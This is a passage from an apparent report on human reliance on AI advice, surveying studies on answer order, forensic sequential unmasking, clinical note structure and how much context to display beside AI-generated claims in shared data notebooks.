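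| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using the forcing designs must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than roughly 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded figures.

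The benefit was also narrower than it appears from the headline result. When Buçinca and colleagues measured the whole decision, including the replacement, the drop in over-reliance from 30% to 26% could have been due to chance. On that measure, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to get more answers right when the AI was wrong, but not people who enjoy it less. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but not more difficult.

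Professionals may behave differently from crowd workers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the verdicts and could then revise it.

Radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts at once agreed with them on 91% of findings, against 89% for those who gave their own view first. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the first group followed 38% of the AI's wrong verdicts and rejected 4% of its right ones, while the second group followed 34% and rejected 6%. As with meals, those who gave their own view first accepted fewer wrong verdicts but rejected more right ones, though the differences are small for a study of this size. For findings that needed urgent care,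 the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed a positive verdict. They may have considered these findings more carefully in either case.

Once the radiologists had committed to a diagnosis, they rarely changed it, revising only 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists rejected more good advice than bad. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the majority opinion of at least ten other radiologists.

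A newer trial suggests that this stubbornness isn't inevitable. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose within an hour. Some saw a customised GPT-4's opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. The system could then compare the two opinions, point out where they differed and comment on each diagnosis.

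Doctors who first answered alone scored 75%, then 82% after they saw the AI's opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Unlike the radiologists, they had explanations and a direct comparison, which may be why they used the advice more.

| | AI's opinion first | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Radiologists: average time per X-ray | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |
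| Radiologists: X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Doctors: overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Doctors: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Doctors: enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |

Chance could explain every difference in this table. Radiologists who gave their own view first did feel that the AI helped their speed less (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2), even though they took no longer. In the doctors' trial, seeing the AI first gave a significant advantage of about 9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI averaged 87% by itself, so a design that led doctors to follow it more closely was likely to do well. The same design could do badly with a weaker AI.

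Accuracy is also a poor measure in the X-ray study. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%, more than either group.

### What disagreement is worth

A reader's own view can expose a wrong inference only if the two differ. How much a disagreement helps depends on how accurate her view is. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

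| | Reader right 60% of the time | Reader right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they disagree | 44 | 26 |
| AI errors among those | 12 | 18 |
| AI errors that the reader shares | 8 | 2 |
| Score if she always accepts the AI's answer | 80 | 80 |
| Score if she always keeps her own answer | 60 | 90 |
| Score if she checks every disagreement and settles it correctly | 92 | 98 |

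If the weaker reader checks the 44 questions where she disagrees with the AI, she finds 12 errors, only slightly more than the 9 or so she would find by checking 44 at random. For the stronger reader, checking disagreements finds more than three times as many errors as the same number of random checks. Both readers do best if they check whenever they disagree with the AI, and the weaker one does badly if she trusts her own answer instead.

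Answering before seeing the AI's output may not encourage people to seek a second opinion. When radiologists saw a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had given their own view first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had seen the AI's output from the start.

In the shop, the colleague's mistakes would have been related to the assistant's because she had the same table. It showed a new supplier and a rise in returns, so she might well have written down the supplier as her own explanation. The assistant's agreement would then have made her more confident. To benefit from going first, she would have needed a better question than "What caused the rise?" Asking "What else changed in March?" might have led her to the returns policy, because answering it requires information that isn't in the table.

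### Evidence before context in forensic science

Forensic scientists have turned the idea into a formal procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners study the evidence and record what it shows before they learn about the suspect or the theory of the case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who examines the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

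The aim is to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner looks at the suspect's sample and then finds the same features in the evidence. The FBI made this kind of mistake when it matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order partly because of an official review's findings on the error.

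Context can change expert judgement. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners were led to believe that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showing the influence of confirmation bias.

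These studies are better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. The fingerprint examiners had already judged the prints without the misleading story, and some still changed their answers. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, people judged the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. Seeing the autopsy results first made no real difference, because people drew a conclusion from them and then changed it to fit the contextual information.

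Changing their minds may have been reasonable, because a single wound often can't show whether someone fired the gun at himself. The researchers suggest that order has little effect when the autopsy either contributes little to the answer or settles it. If so, recording a first view should help most when the evidence is informative but leaves room for interpretation. The shop's example resembles the gunshot cases, because its table provided little evidence about the cause.

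Sequential unmasking would also be harder to run in a notebook than in a laboratory, which can keep news of a confession from an examiner. A colleague reading a notebook can scroll down, or may already have read about the supplier in the team chat.

### Findings before assessment in clinical notes

Many doctors learn to write notes in an order called SOAP, which the physician Larry Weed created. The subjective part records what the patient reports, the objective part records what the doctor finds, and the assessment and plan follow. In an example from *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, a patient reports headaches and poor sleep, and the doctor finds normal vital signs and tender temples. The assessment is a headache from stress and lack of sleep, and the plan is pain relief and stress management.

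Putting facts first doesn't keep inferences out of the facts section. *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* reports that a student described a patient in the physical examination as "appearing fluid overloaded". The student should have recorded the finding itself, which was swelling in the lower legs that kept a dent when pressed. An AI assistant instructed to put facts first could make the same mistake, and its inference would then look more solid because it was listed among the facts.

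Some clinicians now put the assessment and plan at the top of their notes, a format called APSO. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* says that this order has become more popular along with the emphasis on medical decision-making. Its popularity suggests that people find the format convenient, but doesn't show whether they catch more or fewer wrong diagnoses with it.

The best order may depend on whether someone is writing the note or reading it. Weed's order, from observations to a conclusion to a decision, helps a writer who is still working out what is wrong. A doctor who opens the note at night to see which drug to give doesn't need to repeat those steps. Software could ask the writer for the findings first but show the reader the assessment first. A shared notebook could do the same, though readers might never reach the findings.

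### The case for putting the conclusion first

Busy readers often stop early, so many briefings open with the conclusion. The American intelligence directive described earlier also requires the main message up front. If an analysis shows that a kettle overheats, it should open with the recommendation to stop selling the kettle. Otherwise, a manager who stops reading halfway through a table of temperatures would miss the recommendation.

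The same habit makes it more dangerous to open with an unsupported conclusion, because readers who stop there don't see the reasons to doubt it. But an opening can give the main message without going beyond the facts. The shop's note could have started with "Returns rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in March, and we don't yet know why," which would have told those readers the most important point without telling them anything false.

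Choosing which facts to show first involves an inference about what matters. An assistant that has tentatively attributed a rise in returns to a new supplier could list the date the supplier changed, the month returns rose and three complaints about crushed boxes. All of these could be true, and a reader who draws her own conclusion from them will probably blame the supplier too. She may then defend that conclusion more firmly than if the assistant had stated it, because she thinks she reached it herself.

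A team can limit this by deciding which facts to show before anyone has an explanation. In the expanded version of sequential unmasking, examiners begin with the evidence itself and then order the remaining information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. For a change in returns, a team might agree always to show the calculation, the rows left out and any change in policy during the period. Showing the policy change would have helped in the shop. Somebody still has to think of including it, so a fixed list only lets the team make that judgement earlier and more calmly.

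### Which order suits which task?

Taken together, the experiments favour different orders for different tasks:

| Own view first is more likely to help when | The AI's conclusion first is more likely to help when |
|---|---|
| The reader can judge the question well from the facts she has | The AI is usually better at the question than she is |
| She has time to think | She has to act within minutes |
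| Accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one | Both mistakes cost about the same |

An essay in Time describes a Duke University team's test of an AI tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds in brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The tool helped expert radiologists find subtle spots, but it also raised false alarms. The team advised radiologists to read each scan carefully first and use the tool as a second opinion.

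In an ordinary notebook, asking people for their own answer before they see the assistant's is rarely worth the effort. Asking a colleague to guess the return rate would be pointless, since software can calculate it. Asking her why the rate rose makes more sense, but only if a decision depends on the explanation and she knows something the assistant doesn't.

None of these experiments tested showing facts first in a shared workspace, because each participant worked alone with an AI. In a shared notebook, once one analyst has written her view, the next reader sees it along with the facts and may anchor on it. To prevent this, teammates would have to write their views separately before seeing anyone else's.

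The AI can also anchor on the user's view. In a sample of cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't. This happened even though the system had instructions to disregard the doctor's earlier input. An assistant that reads the whole notebook could therefore repeat an analyst's first guess, and she could mistake the repetition for independent support. To get an independent second opinion, the team would have to hide her view from the assistant until it had produced its own.

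## How much context should be shown?

Context here means everything on the screen around an AI statement, including data, code, edit history, sources, the AI's reasoning and colleagues' notes. Readers need enough context to check the statement, but too much can make them miss the detail that matters or assume that so much material must reflect careful work.

The shop's notebook showed too little context, because nothing near the sentence about the supplier gave the colleague a reason to ask about the returns policy. But if the assistant had added its code, the full table, its reasoning and forty earlier messages, she could easily have missed the one message that mentioned the 30-day return period.

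### When more detail hides the error

The best evidence that detail can hide an error comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which predates today's chatbots. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. They all saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but some also saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

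That figure showed that the model did not account for how many bathrooms an apartment of a given size would normally have. It priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Yet people who could see the figure corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction, both in an experiment with 1,250 people and again in one with 750 people and lower prices. For ordinary apartments, seeing how the model worked did not reliably change how closely people followed its predictions.

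Anchoring was one possible reason. Participants had first guessed what the model would predict, and those who could see its workings may have settled on a higher figure. But the gap remained in a later experiment with 800 people that left out the guess. Half of these people also saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led to larger corrections, and the gap between people who saw the workings and people who didn't was no longer reliable. This suggests the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. However, the message also included a request to take the layout into account, rather than only pointing it out.

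Research on language models is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a benefit on LSAT questions. People who saw the model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. They also recovered from 47.5% of its errors, more than any other group.

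The two studies may have had different results because readers could check what they read in only one of them. The study of false trust deliberately gave participants no way to verify the answers, while an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument. However, expert explanations of the LSAT questions brought accuracy to only 55.5%, so the content of an explanation matters too. A long argument about flimsy packaging would be more like the study of false trust, because the shop's notebook contains nothing to test it against.

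There is no good evidence for an ideal length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 AI answers, seven of which had a wrong conclusion. The researchers estimated that people caught the error 54% of the time when the answer was medium-length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But each question came with an answer of only one length, so each figure is based on only two or three questions on average. The longest answer was 150 words, which is short for a notebook.

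How context is arranged may matter as much as how much is shown. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to find any faulty step. People who read the steps as plain text found 73.5% of errors, in about 65 seconds per problem. Those who saw the same reasoning as a diagram found 85.6%, in about 58 seconds. The diagram came with a summary of the problem and colour-coded numbers, so the experiment can't show which feature helped. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, unlike most people who open a colleague's notebook.

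### Explaining the limits in advance

A team could keep the screen simple by explaining the assistant's limits once, when people first use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this idea in a preregistered study, which means they had published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Each of 418 UK adults saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. The screen always showed the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Only the introduction differed between the five groups:

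- no examples
- two examples of confident assessments
- two examples of unconfident assessments
- one example of each
- one example of each, with a demonstration that blurring or rotating an image can greatly change the assessment

Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared both with six measures of the AI's actual performance. The examples made no significant difference. People who saw the demonstration of limits differed from people with no examples on only three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable effect after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Participants' judgements didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

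Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. But the set could explain some of that variation even if people ignored the cases. If everyone always answered "70", they would be exactly right for a set where the AI scored 70% and 20 points off for one where it scored 50%. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction another 5%.

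Participants in this study did not have to accept or reject a diagnosis, so it measured trust rather than reliance. It also kept the amount of information on the screen constant. The study gives a team little reason to expect that a welcome page about the assistant's limits could replace a note beside a doubtful claim.

### Detail on request

Progressive disclosure means showing a short view first and more detail on request. Designers of early office computers used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed using it to explain AI systems, after two studies of a program that rates how positive or negative a text is.

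One version of the program showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Both used the same model, which was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Before using them, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After trying both, they were evenly split on which they preferred, and trusted the two about equally.

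Hiding the detail made some people overestimate the program. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter thought it assessed the text as a whole, when it only added up words. The colours exposed real errors, such as the program marking "isolated" as unimportant in a sad passage. But they also prompted mistaken objections, so detail can lead people to reject good output as well as bad. In a second study with 12 students, some were puzzled that the word "I" counted as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of it to low mood.

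Springer and Whittaker suggest showing the explanation in steps. The first click would show a sentence about the method, the second would show the few words that counted most, and later clicks would show the remaining words and information about the training data. They did not test this sequence. Their second study only compared comments from people who saw the colours while typing with comments from people who clicked a button to see them afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recommend hiding a model's workings until somebody asks for them, but they didn't test that either.

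The main risk in a notebook is that readers will open only what they already doubt. The short view should therefore include anything that might first make them doubt a result. The shop's assistant could hide its code behind a click, but the short view should show that nobody had checked whether the returns policy had changed.

A team can measure whether people open the hidden detail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* put its evidence in boxes that participants had to click, partly so the researchers could record who looked. Opening a box doesn't show that someone understood the evidence, but the evidence can't protect people from over-reliance if nobody opens it.

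### Controls that the reader sets

Readers can also choose for themselves what to see. *VizCopilot* lets them inspect and change the files that a company's chatbot uses for its answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *VizCopilot*, describe a map beside the chat window, with a rectangle for each topic and a dot for each file, email or other item. It works like this:

1. The user asks a question, and the dots for the items that the chatbot retrieved light up.
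2. Clicking a subtopic opens an AI-written summary of the relevant items.
3. A further view shows the items themselves.
4. If the chatbot used the wrong material, the user can drag a better group into the chat and ask again.

The map also shows what the chatbot left out. If the new returns policy had been in the shop's files, the colleague might have noticed an unlit area labelled "Policies" beside an answer about returns.

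Fourteen people tried the system on about 10,000 items from a fictional company. Some employees shared a name, and the chatbot treated them as one person. Ten of the 14 participants noticed the mistake when they looked at the files. The researchers give no comparable figure for the ordinary chatbot, which everyone used first, so it is unclear how much the map helped. Participants said they felt more in control and more confident, but they were less likely to check answers to questions that seemed simple. The study didn't measure how many wrong answers they accepted.

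*I Need to Find That One Chart* (Gu, Palani and Setlur, 2026) describes *SyncSense*, which applies a similar idea to long conversations about data. It shows an outline, a mid-level view and the full transcript side by side. The outline has a row of icons for each exchange, and readers can filter it to show, say, only charts or only findings. They can also drag passages into a summary and use sliders to set its length, technical detail and formality before a language model rewrites it.

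In Tableau's *Rethinking How Data Workers Revisit Analytical Conversations and Communicate Insights* (2026), ten people averaging 11 years of data analysis experience explored a survey of coffee drinkers with ChatGPT. More than a week later, they used *SyncSense* to summarise their work for an executive and for a technical analyst. They used charts to help them remember their analysis and moved between summaries and details. They liked help with tone and clarity but didn't want the AI to write the whole summary.

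The study examined how people go back over an analysis. It didn't compare *SyncSense* with an ordinary transcript or measure whether the summaries were correct. The outline could mislead readers, because a language model groups the exchanges and picks out the insights. If the model left out a doubt raised halfway through, someone who read only the outline wouldn't see it. Setting the slider to "short" could remove the same doubt from the summary.

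### More detail when more is at stake

A workspace could also adjust how much evidence it displays according to how much time a mistake would waste. The shop's break-even error rate for checking was about 7%, assuming a mistake would waste ten hours. If the team were about to cancel the supplier's contract and a mistake would waste 100 hours, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.7%. The same sentence could therefore appear alone in a weekly update, but with its evidence open beside it when the team is deciding whether to cancel.

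Software can detect some of these situations, such as when a forecast uses the claim, but it can't easily detect that a manager has read the claim in an email and is about to act on it.

Using the system's own uncertainty to decide when to show more context is risky, because the display would be shortest when the model is confidently wrong, which is when the reader most needs the evidence. Events that software can observe directly, such as missing values or removed rows, are safer triggers.

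The red message about unusual apartments is a tested example of a display that changes with the case. But the researchers knew where to put it because they had created those apartments to expose the model's weakness. They suggest that a second model could learn to flag unusual cases. That might work for the two very expensive autumn sales in the house-price notebook, but it probably wouldn't have helped the shop, where the data looked normal and the important fact was missing.

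### What people like and what makes them accurate

People's preferences are weak evidence about how much context they need. The users of the writing program expected more detail to mean more accuracy, although both versions gave the same ratings. Friedman and colleagues cite a note-taking study by Chen and colleagues in which people preferred more AI help but did better on a test after receiving a moderate amount.

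People sometimes perform best with the format they prefer, but researchers have to measure both preference and performance to know whether they do. The diagram of mathematical reasoning was the most popular format, and people also found the most errors with it.

Several participants in the *VizCopilot* study asked to keep the map hidden until they needed it. The tool showed it by default, partly because people often don't realise that they need to check an answer. That reasoning is plausible, but *VizCopilot* didn't test whether people accept fewer errors when the map is always visible. A team could reasonably let readers choose the layout and font size while keeping warnings and open questions visible to everyone.

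### Colleagues with different settings

Analysts in the IntentLint interviews wanted different amounts of detail, and letting each person choose how much to see would satisfy them. But colleagues could then discuss the same sentence without seeing the same evidence. Suppose one analyst hides all notes and her teammate shows them. He reads that nobody has checked the returns policy and assumes she knows. She sees only the supplier claim and takes his silence as agreement.

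Review marks would also become harder to interpret, because two reviewers could both approve the claim with the evidence hidden.

One solution is a core view that nobody can switch off, with personal settings for everything else. The workspace could also record which evidence a reviewer had open when she approved a statement. The studies of *VizCopilot* and *SyncSense* tested neither idea, because their participants worked alone.

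### A default view for one statement

Here is how the core view could look for the shop's supplier claim. It puts the figures first, as one analyst requested in the interviews, though evidence on the order of presentation is limited.

| What the reader sees | Reason for the line | Has anyone tested the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns rose from 4.1% in February to 6.3% in March. Open the calculation." | The reader can check the figures with one click. | Partly. Links to accurate web pages reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it didn't include links to notebook cells. |
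| "Inferred by the assistant: the new packaging supplier may have caused the rise." | The reader can tell the guess from the figures. | Not directly. |
| "Not checked: whether the returns policy changed." | The reader has a specific question to ask. | No. Some analysts found errors faster when an AI had stated its assumptions, but the tasks differed. |
| "Unusual: the calculation leaves out 40 orders." (Only when this applies.) | A warning draws attention to something that other details could hide. | Partly. A similar warning helped people correct apartment prices. |
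| "Used in: savings forecast. Reviewed: figures only." | The reader sees what depends on the claim and what a colleague has checked. | No. |
| "Show more: code, data, prompt, reasoning, colleagues' notes." | Extra material doesn't crowd out the lines above. | Partly. Extra detail hid errors in apartment prices, but the researchers didn't test hiding it behind a click. |

Showing six lines for every statement would bring back the problem of too much context. A notebook with 80 calculations and 20 causal claims would have 600 such lines. If the team kept all six for each causal claim but showed only the first for each calculation, plus a warning where one applied, there would be about 200.
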